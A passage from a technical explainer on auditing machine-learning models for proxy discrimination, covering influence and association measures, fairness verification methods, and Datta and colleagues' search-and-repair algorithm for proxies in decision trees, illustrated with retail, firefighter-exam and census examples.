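One pair of people for whom the output changes proves that the step is influential, but finding no such pair only puts a probable upper limit on the influence. After 18,445 pairs without a change, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the influence is below about 0.00016, or one change in 6,000 replacements. That may be well under the threshold, but the model could still have a rule that applies only to very unusual people, or to people whom the dataset does not include.

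To prove that changing a step can never change the output, the auditor has to reason about the program instead of running it on examples. This is called static analysis. An analysis is sound if every program it classifies as free of influence really is. A sound analysis may still fail to show that a program is free of influence, because it usually relies on approximations.

The simplest approximation tracks the range of values each unit in a network could take. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs, a protected attribute between 0 and 8 and another attribute between −1 and 1. One hidden unit adds six times the second input to the first, and another subtracts six times the second input from the first. Both results must lie between −6 and 14. The units replace negative results with 0, so their activations lie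 between 0 and 14. The output is 1 minus a tenth of each activation, so it must lie between −1.8 and 1.

These bounds are correct but too wide. An output of −1.8 would require both activations to be 14, which no input can produce, and the true minimum is −0.6. If the network approved everyone with an output above −1, it would approve every possible applicant, so the protected attribute could not affect the decision, but these bounds could not prove it. Analysts can narrow the bounds by tracking how the units depend on each other, or by dividing the inputs into smaller regions and analysing each one.

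Many proofs of no influence compare two copies of the network. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the usual set-up. Both copies receive the same values for every input except the sensitive one, and the analyst checks whether their outputs can differ. Interference is defined the same way, but for an intermediate step instead of an input.

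Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) report in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* that a previous method with definite guarantees had scaled only to networks with two hidden units. They illustrate their method with a small network that approves or denies credit based on the applicant's age and the amount requested. They divide the possible amounts into ranges but leave age undivided, because they are testing whether age matters when the amount is fixed. They proved that age has no effect on requests in the lowest 54 percent of the range and found that it does matter in the next 21 percent. They left the top 25 percent unanalysed to save time. They point out that the sensitive input could equally be a zip code that stands in for age.

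*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) presents a faster method that also divides the inputs into regions as needed. Its example is a network that makes hiring decisions from an interview score of 1 to 5, up to five years of experience, and sex. For each of the 30 combinations of score and experience, the analysis compares a man with a woman. It first fails to reach a verdict on all 30 together, so it separates the high scores and proves that sex makes no difference for the 12 combinations with a score of 4 or 5. Another split proves the same for the six with a score of 3, which means sex has no effect on at least 60 percent of the combinations. The network does use sex in at least one other case, accepting a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but rejecting a man with the same record.

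Partial guarantees like this are useful because complete ones are hard to obtain for ordinary networks. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, cite an earlier study that tried to verify 25 classifiers. It found that the sensitive attribute could change the output of 19 and was inconclusive for the other six. Zhang and Sun therefore build the guarantee into training. They start with a network that a verifier has proved to be unaffected by the sensitive attribute, then train it with updates that they prove preserve this property. The updates are based on randomised response, a survey technique that protects sensitive answers by mixing in random ones.

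Ma and colleagues instead repair a network after training. Their method guarantees that each person in a chosen set gets the same decision as everyone who is similar to them apart from the protected attribute. For everyone else, the improvement was measured but is not guaranteed. On average, the repair removed about 96 percent of the unfairness across the full datasets and 93 percent across the whole input space, compared with 71 and 73 percent for the best earlier method.

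Current software can produce both kinds of evidence. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolbox with a sound mode and a sampling mode. The sampling mode can handle networks that are too large for the sound mode, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees, so readers of a claim that a network is "verified" need to know which mode produced it. The paper also defines a Verified Fairness score, the proportion of inputs for which the toolbox has formally proved fairness.

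What the analysts held fixed also matters. Some definitions of fairness let the two people being compared differ slightly in other respects, such as by a few years of age. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that the strictest such definitions make counterexamples inevitable if a decision depends on any continuous attribute. With an income cutoff of $30,000, for example, a man who earns $30,001 and a woman who earns $29,999 get different decisions, even if the model ignores sex. A test of influence avoids this problem by keeping everything else the same.

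A more important limitation is that these proofs all concern inputs, so they do not rule out proxies that the network computes internally. To rule out the influence of a particular step, the auditor could apply the same methods to p2, treating u as the sensitive input. But the auditor would first have to find the step and specify which values p2's other inputs can take.

### Combinations that no real person has

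When the auditor replaces a person's result with someone else's, the new result may be impossible given that person's other data. A model might receive "30 years of work experience" for a 20-year-old, or "pregnant" for someone whose other data clearly describe a man. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its response may have little to do with how it treats real people.

Replacing one value at a time can produce a nonzero measured influence even when the true influence is 0. Suppose a program stores each applicant's sex in two places and rejects the application if the two records disagree. Half of the applicants are women, and the records always agree, so the program never rejects anyone. But if the auditor replaces one record with that of a randomly chosen applicant, the records disagree half of the time, so the program rejects half of the applications and the measured influence is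 0.5. Replacing both records with those of the same randomly chosen applicant gives the correct influence of 0.

Datta, Sen and Zick deliberately break the correlations between inputs. In the moving company, men can usually lift more than women, so an auditor who always changed sex and lifting ability together could not tell which of them the model uses. To separate the two, the auditor has to consider unusual people, such as women with the lifting ability of a typical man. Such women are uncommon but do exist, so using them as a test case is easier to defend than using a pregnant man.

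One compromise is to choose donors who resemble the person being tested. Datta, Sen and Zick allow other ways of choosing the replacement values, such as using a fixed default or the features of one particular person. But requiring complete realism would make the measure useless for intermediate steps. The result of p1 depends only on the person's features, so a donor with identical features would always have the same result. Every step would have an influence of 0, even in a model that explicitly bases its decisions on race.

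The cases also don't need to be completely realistic, because p2's output depends only on its inputs. In the masked tree, the rest of the program uses u and the customer's engagement, but not her purchases. Giving a vitamin buyer the result of someone who bought camping gear contradicts her purchase history, but that contradiction cannot affect the output. All four combinations of u and engagement are common among real customers, so the influence of 0.5 does not depend on impossible cases.

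An auditor can make the same check in other models by listing p2's inputs other than u and seeing which of the new combinations occur in the data. If most of the changed outputs come from combinations that never occur, the measured influence is weak evidence about how the model treats real people. The check is harder for neural networks, where replacing an activation can produce a combination that would never otherwise occur in the network.

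The objection does not affect proofs that a step has no influence, because if no combination of values can change the output, no realistic combination can either. But it applies to the violations that a static analysis reports, since many analyses cover every combination within a given range, including any that no real person has. The 21 percent in the credit example likewise depends on treating all amounts as equally common. Urban and colleagues note that an analyst who knows how often people request each amount can weight the result accordingly.

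## Association: when the result of a step counts as a proxy

The other half of the test is whether a step's result is associated with the protected attribute. In the masked tree, the result matched the attribute perfectly, but real proxies don't, and researchers disagree about how to score them.

### Prediction in both directions

Datta and colleagues first define a perfect proxy. Let U be the result of a step and Z the protected attribute. U is a perfect proxy for Z if some function always gives the correct Z from U, and another always gives the correct U from Z. Any functions will do, so the labels don't matter. A step that outputs 0 for every pregnant customer and 1 for everyone else is as good a proxy as one that does the reverse.

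A definition that required only that U predict Z would flag nearly every model, because enough inputs together can predict almost any attribute. Datta and colleagues give the example of a zip code whose final digit alone is a proxy for race. Suppose a city has 1,000 equally populated zip codes, and everyone in the even-numbered ones belongs to one racial group and everyone in the odd-numbered ones to another. The zip code predicts race perfectly, but race only narrows the zip code down to 500 possibilities, so the whole zip code is not a perfect proxy. A model could use the first four digits to estimate delivery times without using race at all, but if it checks whether the last digit is even, the result of that check is a perfect proxy.

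Requiring the sensitive attribute to predict the step's result, as well as the reverse, can exclude some proxies. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) discusses *James v Eastleigh*, a British case about a swimming pool that gave free entry to people over the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay, while women of the same age did not. UK judges ask whether everyone the rule disadvantages has the protected characteristic, but they don't require the rule to disadvantage everyone who has it. A step that picked out these men would reveal the sex of everyone it selected, but it would fail the two-way definition because most men are younger or older, so sex would not predict its result.

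### Entropy and the graded measure

Datta and colleagues grade imperfect proxies using entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Learning that an event with probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a one-in-two event provides 1 bit and a one-in-four event provides 2. Entropy, written H, is the average information over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If 5 percent of shoppers are pregnant, pregnancy status has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, because the answer is usually "no", which provides little information.

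H(Z|U) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains after learning U, and H(U|Z) is the reverse. H(U,Z) is the entropy of the pair. The measure is

association = 1 − (H(U|Z) + H(Z|U)) / H(U,Z)

It is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if U and Z are independent. An auditor compares it with the threshold ε.

Suppose half of a store's shoppers are pregnant, and a step guesses correctly for 90 percent of the pregnant shoppers and 90 percent of the others. After learning the guess, the auditor has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left about pregnancy. The case is symmetrical, so H(U|Z) is also 0.47. The entropy of the pair is 1 + 0.47 = 1.47 bits, and the association is 1 − 0.94/1.47 = 0.36. The score falls quickly as the guesses get worse:

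| Correct guesses in each group | Association |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 70% | 0.06 |

A step that correctly predicts the sensitive attribute for 70 percent of people can have an association score of only 0.06, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss a step that predicts it correctly for 90 percent.

The association also depends on the number of possible results. In the retail example, the product a customer bought reveals whether she is pregnant, but knowing whether she is pregnant still leaves two equally likely products. The association is therefore 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. By the same calculation, the zip code in the imaginary city scores only 0.10. This low score helps keep models that use zip codes harmlessly from being flagged, but models whose inputs have few values are less protected. Inputs also count as intermediate computations, so an auditor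 with a threshold of 0.4 would wrongly flag the no-use tree because of its product input.

Datta and colleagues call their measure normalised mutual information, but several formulas share that name. Theirs divides the mutual information by the entropy of the pair. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, report that the most popular version divides by the average of the two separate entropies. A score of 0.5 on the first formula becomes 0.67 on the second, so a threshold is hard to interpret unless the auditor says which formula it applies to.

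Jerdee and colleagues also argue that a one-way measure can be more informative. A person's city determines their country, but not the reverse, and a symmetrical score doesn't show this difference. They study algorithms that sort objects into groups, but an auditor could also report each direction separately. In the imaginary city, knowing the zip code would remove 100 percent of the uncertainty about race, while knowing race would remove only 10 percent of the uncertainty about the zip code.

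### The firefighters' exams

The New Haven promotion rule shows that a result can be revealing even when its score is low. In Datta and colleagues' analysis, the whole rule scored 0.044, lower than either of its branches (0.051 and 0.060). The counts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v DeStefano Certiorari* (2009) help explain why. The city had eight vacancies for lieutenant and seven for captain, and only the top scorers were eligible for immediate promotion. The last column applies the formula to the Court's counts.

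| Exam | Eligible | Not eligible | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 10 white, 0 minority | 33 white, 34 minority | 0.084 |
| Captain | 7 white, 2 minority | 18 white, 14 minority | 0.015 |
| Both | 17 white, 2 minority | 51 white, 48 minority | 0.043 |

All 10 candidates eligible for promotion to lieutenant were white, so a candidate's group could be inferred with certainty from eligibility. The association score was still low, because the other 67 of the 77 candidates were ineligible, and knowing that a candidate was ineligible gave almost no information about their group. Of those 67, 34 belonged to a minority, compared with 34 of all 77. Combining the lieutenant and captain exams lowered the score further, because two Hispanic candidates were eligible for captain, so eligibility no longer guaranteed that a candidate was white.

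The recalculated score for the whole rule is close to the published one, but the branch scores are not, possibly because they cover different populations. The definition scores a step's result over everyone, including people who never reach that step, so Datta and colleagues may have run each branch on all 118 firefighters. The table uses only the candidates for each rank. Datta and colleagues also count three minority candidates who met the criteria for captain, while the Court counts two. On the table's figures, only the lieutenant branch has a stronger association than the whole rule. An auditor testing a step that few people reach should therefore state which population the score covers.

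### When one value reveals membership

The main objection to the measure is that it is an average. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people belong to a protected group, and a step outputs "yes" for ten people, all of them members. A "yes" always indicates a member, but the association is only 0.03. The step's influence is at most 0.02, because so few people get a "yes". The step would pass both halves of the test, even if the model rejected those ten people solely because of the "yes".

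Weerts and colleagues point out that where same-sex couples cannot marry, a person who has only same-sex relationships will never have been married, but a straight person may be single, married, divorced or widowed. Averaging over both groups understates the link between sexual orientation and marital status for the first group, where it is nearly exact, because it is loose for the second. They recommend also looking at the contingency table, which shows how many people have each combination of values.

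They demonstrate this on the Adult dataset, the census data from earlier examples. One column gives each person's relationship to the householder, with values such as "husband" and "wife". On a scale from 0 to 1, its mutual information with sex was only 0.271, although nearly every husband was recorded as male and nearly every wife as female. The score was low because it averages over all the column's values, including some, such as "unmarried", that are less closely associated with sex.

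An association can also be confined to part of the population. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Berkeley's 1973 admissions, which seemed to disfavour women overall, although individual departments showed either no bias or the opposite bias. The FairTest tool repeatedly splits the population into smaller groups, choosing the splits that make the association strongest. It finds combinations of facts about people for which the association is strong, whereas the objection to averages concerns particular values of a single step that reveal the sensitive attribute.

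### Testing each value separately

Sharma (2026) proposes scoring an input feature by its most revealing value in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. For each value, the auditor calculates what share of the people with that value belong to the protected group, and flags the feature if any share reaches a threshold T. For a numerical feature, the auditor first divides the values into regions, such as ten equally large groups. The regions can't be too small, because if each contained one person, some region would always consist entirely of group members.

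A fixed threshold such as 95 percent is simple but treats groups unequally. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person belongs to a group, given some evidence, are the prior odds multiplied by a number B that measures the strength of the evidence. A probability of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1. If half of the population belongs to the group, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so B must be 19. If only 3 percent belong, the prior odds are 3 to 97, so B must be about 614. A feature could therefore be strong evidence that someone belongs to a small minority and still never raise the probability to 95 percent.

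Sharma therefore fixes B and lets the threshold vary with the group's share of the population, π:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

| Group's share of the population (π) | B needed under a fixed 95% rule | Threshold T if B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

In simulations with 10,000 records, Sharma made 20 percent of people group members and varied how they were distributed across the feature. The correlation was 0.57 when membership rose smoothly with the feature, but only 0.02 when members were concentrated in one narrow band in the middle. The highest share of members in any region was similar in both cases, at 0.81 and 0.78 respectively.

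On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged several countries of birth, including China, as proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander. Of the people born in China, 97.5 percent belonged to this group. Mutual information ranked the United States above all of these countries, although only 1 percent of people born there belonged to the group. Most people in the data were born in the United States, so knowing whether someone was born there gave more information about group membership on average.

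The lower threshold for small groups is open to challenge. At 37 percent, most people with the flagged value don't belong to the group. In the Adult data, the test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the race category "other", although only about 20 percent of people born there were in that category. Being born there makes membership much more likely than the base rate, but it doesn't establish any individual's category. A regulator concerned with groups might accept the lower threshold, while one concerned with inferences about individuals might prefer a fixed threshold.

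The test also measures association in only one direction. In the retail example, everyone who bought vitamins was pregnant, so the test would flag the product input of the no-use tree. Sharma presents the test as a way to screen individual inputs, and it doesn't check whether the model uses what an input reveals. It can also miss inputs that reveal membership only in combination. An auditor could extend the test to the answers a model computes. The no-use tree's question would then pass and the masked tree's would fail, as in the original test.

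Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Lenders stand to benefit from a test that covers only single inputs, but readers can easily check the arithmetic behind the threshold.

Neither approach determines where to set the threshold. Sharma suggests comparing against features that reviewers have already accepted. Credit scores, for example, differ between demographic groups, but lenders generally treat them as acceptable. The measure of association depends on the model. Researchers use squared correlation for linear regression and usually train probes to read attributes from a neural network's activations.

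### Chance findings

A step can appear to be a proxy by chance. If New Haven had drawn its ten eligible lieutenants at random from the 77 candidates, all ten would have been white about once in 570 draws. The captain result is weaker evidence, because a random draw would have produced two or fewer minority candidates 22 percent of the time.

The more steps an auditor tests, the more false alarms to expect. Testing 1,000 unrelated steps with a 5 percent risk of error on each should produce about 50. In the appendix to their privacy paper, Datta and colleagues describe two remedies. In the first, the auditor repeatedly splits the data in two, searches for proxies in one part, and keeps only those confirmed often enough in the other. In the second, the auditor shuffles the data to break any real link between the step and the attribute, and measures how often the shuffled data produce an equally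 high score. The auditor then applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. With a total risk of 5 percent, the lieutenant result would pass only if the auditor had tested at most 28 steps.

Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the second remedy, shuffling, tests whether there is any association, while the auditor wants to know whether the association exceeds ε. In a dataset as large as Adult, even a score of 0.001 would be too high to attribute to chance, though it would hardly matter in practice.

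Association scores can be misleadingly high for steps with many possible results. Jerdee and colleagues show that a labelling that puts every object in its own group has the highest possible mutual information, although it contains no information about the true groups. If each of the 118 firefighters had a unique payroll number, that number would have an association of 0.14 with minority status, more than twice the score of either branch in the published analysis. One correction is to subtract the average score of random labellings with the same group sizes. Another is to group the results before scoring them.

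Looking for the most revealing value creates a similar bias, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Sharma therefore compares the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of each share, and excludes values with fewer than 30 records. For the lieutenant branch, with B = 19, the threshold for identifying white candidates would be 96 percent. All ten eligible candidates were white, but the cautious estimate from ten people is 83 percent, so the branch would pass.

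### Attributes that the auditor has to estimate

Lenders often don't know their applicants' race, and instead estimate it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. The method gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using public data, such as the census, when a developer lacks data on an attribute.

Errors in the estimates usually make proxies look weaker. Suppose half of the population belongs to a group, and the method gives every member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. If 95 percent of the people with some value are members, their average probability is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, which is below a 95 percent threshold that the true share meets. Errors lower the two-way measure more. If the auditor tests a perfect proxy against labels that are right for 90 percent of each group, its measured association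 drops from 1 to 0.36.

Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold to the figure a true proxy would be expected to reach, 0.86 in this example. The auditor needs a sample of people whose attribute is known to measure how accurate the estimates are. The correction also assumes that, within each group, the errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. This assumption fails for zip codes, because the method uses a person's address to estimate race. An auditor testing a zip code against these estimates would partly be comparing the zip code with itself, and could find an association even where the real one was weak.

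## Finding proxies in decision trees and forests

An auditor can search a whole model for proxies by measuring the association and influence of every step. Datta and colleagues built and tested such a search in 2017, mainly on decision trees and on random forests, which combine the outputs of many trees. Trees suit the method because each question and each branch is already a separate step.

### Combining the two thresholds

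A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use of a protected attribute if it contains a step whose association with the attribute is at least ε and whose influence on the output is greater than δ. The same step must pass both thresholds, so a strong proxy in one part of a model and an influential step in another do not together amount to proxy use.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the definition requires a perfect proxy with any influence at all, which is the strict version Datta and colleagues started from. Lowering ε catches weaker proxies, and raising δ excludes steps that seldom affect the model's output. Datta and colleagues let the auditor choose both values, but suggest starting with steps that are both strong proxies and highly influential.

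### The search

The algorithm works through the program as follows:

1. List every expression in the program, including the whole model, each branch, each question and each input.
2. Cut out one expression and treat the rest of the program as p2. If the same expression appears in several places, try every combination of the copies.
3. Run the expression on everyone in the dataset, count how often each result occurs with each value of the protected attribute, and calculate the association.
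4. If the association reaches ε, calculate the influence by replacing people's results with those of random donors.
5. Report the expression as a witness if it passes both thresholds.

The table shows the scores for the masked tree from the retail example, which splits first on whether the customer bought vitamins or lotion and then on her engagement.

| Expression cut out | Association with pregnancy | Influence |
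|---|---|---|
| Whole tree | 0 | 0.5 |
| Question about vitamins and lotion | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product bought | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Branch for buyers of vitamins or lotion | 0 | 0.25 |
| Branch for everyone else | 0 | 0.25 |
| Engagement question, in one branch | 0 | 0.25 |
| Engagement question, in both branches | 0 | 0.5 |

With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the search reports only the question about vitamins and lotion. Every expression in the table has enough influence to pass, so the result depends only on the association.

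Datta and colleagues prove that the search is sound, meaning that every step it reports passes both thresholds, and complete, meaning that it reports every step that does. Both proofs are simple because the search tries everything on its list. The guarantees do not cover proxies missing from the list, such as those spread over many different steps. Datta and colleagues say in their companion paper that the definition does not cover every type of indirect discrimination, so even a complete search can miss some. The proofs also assume that the auditor knows the true population distribution. In practice the auditor has a sample, and a step close to a threshold can end up on the wrong side of it.

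### How the number of steps grows

A single decision tree has a manageable number of expressions to test. A tree with ten questions on every path contains 1,023 questions, and each adds three expressions: the question, the input it refers to, and the branch that begins with it. That makes about 3,000 expressions, not counting constants, and the number grows roughly in proportion to the size of the tree.

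Forests are harder because they add up the outputs of their trees, so any group of trees counts as a possible step, like any group of terms in a linear model. A forest of 100 trees has about 10³⁰ such groups. The number of possible steps grows exponentially with the number of trees in a forest or terms in a linear model, whereas in a single decision tree it grows roughly in proportion to the tree's size.

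Even the estimate for single trees depends on Datta and colleagues' assumption that no expression appears more than a fixed number of times. If a tree refers to a person's age in 20 places, trying every combination of those copies takes more than a million tests for that one input.

The time per step also depends on the type of model. Datta and colleagues timed the search on models trained on the Adult census data. The time grew in proportion to the number of people in the dataset for a decision tree and a random forest, but with the square of that number for logistic regression. The search can save time by trying each possible result once per person. This works for questions in a tree, which have two answers, but not for partial sums in a logistic regression, which can be different for almost everyone.

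In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) called the 2017 method, which two of them had helped to develop, "prohibitively expensive to apply at scale to real-world models". For linear regression, they replaced the search through groups of terms with an optimisation problem.

### One rule written two ways

Like the definition, the search depends on how a program is written, and the no-use tree from the retail example shows how easily this can change a verdict. The tree uses a single test to send the baby advertisement to customers who bought vitamins or alcohol. A programmer could instead write two conditions joined by "or", one for vitamins and one for alcohol, and every customer would still see the same advertisement.

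The condition "bought vitamins" is associated with pregnancy, although the single question is not. Of the 800 customers, 200 bought vitamins, and all of them are pregnant. Of the other 600, only 200 are pregnant. Knowing whether a customer bought vitamins reduces the uncertainty about pregnancy from 1 bit to 0.69 bits, and knowing whether a customer is pregnant leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about whether they bought vitamins. The entropy of the pair is 1.5 bits, so the association is 1 − (0.69 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.21.

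The influence of "bought vitamins" depends on what the customer actually bought:

- Vitamin buyers are a quarter of customers. They lose the baby advertisement if the donor did not buy vitamins, which happens three quarters of the time. This contributes 3/16.
- Lotion and camping gear buyers are half of customers. They gain the baby advertisement if the donor bought vitamins, which happens a quarter of the time. This contributes 2/16.
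- Alcohol buyers get the baby advertisement either way, so they contribute nothing.

The influence is therefore 5/16, or about 0.31. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.3, the version with two conditions fails because of "bought vitamins", while the single question passes. This comparison leaves out the product input. Including it would make both versions fail at these thresholds.

There is a case for failing the rule. A vitamin buyer gets the advertisement because of a condition that only pregnant customers meet, and if the retailer later deleted the condition about alcohol, only pregnant customers would get it. Equal outcomes for the two groups are not enough to pass the rule. Tschantz (2022) points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, which classifies such definitions, that this one requires a model to use a proxy but does not require outcomes to differ between groups.

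Letting the rule pass seems more reasonable, though, because it doesn't separate buyers by pregnancy. It treats vitamin buyers differently from lotion buyers, although both are pregnant, and the same as alcohol buyers, who are not.

This might suggest passing any rule that a programmer could write without a proxy. But that standard would also pass the masked tree, which does sort customers by pregnancy. Consider two questions about what a customer bought:

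| Product | Pregnant | Vitamins or alcohol? | Vitamins or camping gear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lotion | Yes | No | No |
| Alcohol | No | Yes | No |
| Camping gear | No | No | Yes |

Neither answer alone is associated with pregnancy, but the two answers match for every pregnant customer and differ for everyone else. A decision tree could split on these two answers and then on engagement, and output the baby advertisement whenever an odd number of the three answers is yes. Every customer would get the same advertisement as from the masked tree, but the search would find no proxy because every question and every branch in the new tree has an association of 0 with pregnancy.

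The opposite standard, under which a model fails if a programmer could write the same rule using a proxy, is too strict. Whenever a model's inputs reveal the protected attribute, a programmer can add a proxy and then cancel out its effect, so every such model would fail.

An auditor could catch the rewritten masked tree by scoring each question only among the customers who reach it on a given path. Among those who answer yes to the first question, the second separates vitamin buyers from alcohol buyers, so it is a perfect proxy. But this scoring can also flag harmless rules. Suppose a tree asks whether a customer bought vitamins or camping gear, ignores the answer, and then applies the no-use rule. Among customers who answered yes, the no-use rule's question separates vitamin buyers from camping gear buyers, so the rule would fail.

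### Equivalent trees in practice

Different trees often make the same decisions. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) counted such duplicates among trees that had at most three questions on any path and were nearly as good as the best one for a dataset. For COMPAS, which records whether people were arrested again within two years of leaving prison, there were about 12,785 of these trees but only about 2,135 different decision rules. For a dataset about who would accept a coupon, there were 666 trees and 55 rules. A training algorithm usually returns one of these trees, and the choice among equivalent ones is largely arbitrary.

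McTavish and colleagues found a similar problem with measures of input importance, though they were not studying proxies. In one example, two trees returned yes only if the same two conditions were met. A standard measure gave the first condition twice the importance of the second in one tree and half in the other, only because the trees checked the conditions in a different order.

McTavish and colleagues convert the data into yes-or-no inputs, then translate each tree into a short list of sufficient conditions for each outcome. Equivalent trees produce the same list, so an auditor who searched it would give them the same verdict, but that verdict might be wrong. If each product becomes a separate input, the no-use rule becomes "vitamins or alcohol" with two separate conditions, which is the version that fails. A verdict that depends only on a model's decisions also falls under the 2017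 impossibility theorem, so it must violate at least one of the theorem's four requirements.

A more modest approach is to rewrite a tree in several ways and see whether the verdict changes. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, make this easier by proving that a computer can check in polynomial time whether two trees always agree, meaning the time does not grow exponentially with the size of the trees. They also show that the translation McTavish and colleagues use can take exponentially long. If a proxy appears in one version of a tree but not in the others, the auditor has reason to look more closely before concluding that the model uses it.

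### What the search found

In their main experiment, Datta and colleagues imagined a financial company that wanted to find high-income customers without considering marital status. They trained a decision tree on the Adult data, leaving out the marital status column. The search found a strong proxy based on the "relationship" column, which is essentially a more detailed version of marital status.

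After that column was deleted too, the search found another proxy in the newly trained tree, with both thresholds at 0.1. The training algorithm had built this proxy from other columns by combining three conditions: age 31 or younger, sex coded as 0, and a capital loss of at most $1,882.50. A comparison of outcomes would have suggested that the problem was solved, because the new tree's predictions had only a low association with marital status.

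The experiment shows that deleting a column does not guarantee that a model is free of proxies, but the second proxy may have been much weaker than the first. If half of a population is married, a step that correctly predicts the marital status of 75 percent of both married and unmarried people has an association with marital status of about 0.10.

Datta and colleagues also searched for proxies in three other settings, without giving scores for what they found:

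| Setting | Attribute left out | Proxy found | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising contraceptives to women in Indonesia, using a 1987 survey | Religion | Low level of education | Potentially concerning |
| Identifying Portuguese students likely to get poor grades, using about 700 records | Alcohol use | Little time spent studying | Acceptable |
| Advertising credit cards, using data on about 10,000 American families | Health | Number of children in one model, income in another | Children possibly inappropriate, income acceptable |

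In the contraception and student cases, the search first pointed to an expression that combined more than one attribute. The contraception model predicted that women under 31 with little education and fewer than four children would not use contraception. Datta and colleagues found that education alone was more closely associated with religion than the whole expression was, and had nearly as much influence. The student model predicted failure for students who studied little and whose fathers had little education. Study time alone had more influence than the whole expression and nearly as strong an association with drinking.

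These details affected how they judged the models. They considered the use of study time appropriate, even though it is associated with drinking, because it is clearly relevant to grades. They would have been more worried if the proxy had been the father's education, because the model might have been inferring a student's behaviour from family background. An auditor should therefore examine the parts of a reported expression before deciding what is wrong with it.

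The companion paper includes a smaller example, based on 125 credit applications in Japan. The dataset comes with rules written by an expert, one of which denies credit to unmarried women without jobs. A comment in the file calls that rule "quite discriminatory". Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree without using the applicants' sex. The tree's decisions had an association of only 0.005 with sex, compared with 0.020 for its first question, whether the applicant was jobless. They note that a lender might justify asking about employment.

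These figures are weak evidence because there are so few applicants. Two unrelated yes-or-no facts about 125 people have an average association of around 0.004 by chance, so 0.005 is indistinguishable from none. An association of 0.020 would be unusual for one unrelated question, but less surprising as the highest score among many such questions.

The proxies in a real model aren't known in advance, so Datta and colleagues also planted some. Using the student data, they trained one tree to predict grades and another to predict alcohol use, then inserted the second tree at random positions in the first. The search found the planted proxy every time. As they acknowledge, the completeness proof already guaranteed this, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works. It doesn't show how well the search would find a proxy that someone had split into pieces.

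### Repairing a model

If someone decides that a reported proxy is unacceptable, a second algorithm can remove it without retraining the model. It replaces part of the program with a constant, which cannot be a proxy:

1. List the expressions inside the proxy and the proxy itself. If the proxy is a question in a tree, include the branches that follow it.
2. For each expression, find the constant that would preserve the most accuracy. For a branch of a decision tree, this is the most common correct outcome among the training examples that reach it.
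3. Keep the replacements that bring the proxy's association or influence down to its threshold or below.
4. Make the replacement that leaves the model most accurate, then search again.

The process always ends, because each replacement makes the program smaller. The algorithm can always find a replacement that works, since it can replace the whole proxy. Datta and colleagues prove that the repaired program contains no unacceptable steps above both thresholds.

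In the masked tree, the algorithm could replace the answer to the question about vitamins and lotion with a constant "yes". The tree would then send the baby advertisement to everyone with high engagement and nobody else. Pregnant customers would see the same advertisement as before, but everyone else would see a different one, so the repaired tree would agree with the original for only half of the customers.

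Datta and colleagues tested how much repair changes a model's predictions by planting perfect proxies for alcohol use in a decision tree that predicted grades, with both thresholds set to 0.01. As they increased the planted proxy's influence, agreement between the repaired and original trees' predictions fell linearly.

A calculation explains the straight line. Suppose a yes-or-no step affects the outcome for a share r of people, and its answer is "yes" for a share q of both these people and the whole population, where q is at least half. Replacing a person's answer with a donor's changes the outcome with probability r × 2q(1 − q), which is the influence. Repairing the model by replacing the answer with a constant "yes" changes the outcome for a share r × (1 − q) of people. This share equals the influence divided by 2q, so it is always between half of the influence and all of it. For example,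 if q = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the influence is 0.16 and the repair changes 10 percent of predictions.

Agreement with the original model differs from accuracy because some of the original predictions were wrong. Some repairs changed no predictions, because the software that Datta and colleagues used to train their trees left unnecessary questions in place, which the repair algorithm could replace.

A repair can also leave the proxy in place. In their companion paper, Datta and colleagues trained a tree on the Adult data without the column for sex. The tree's first split was on relationship status, a proxy for sex. The repair algorithm kept this split and replaced a split on education further down a branch, which was enough to reduce the first split's influence to an acceptable level. The repaired tree still separated most men from women at the first split, but that split made less difference to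 the outcome.

### Small models and current practice

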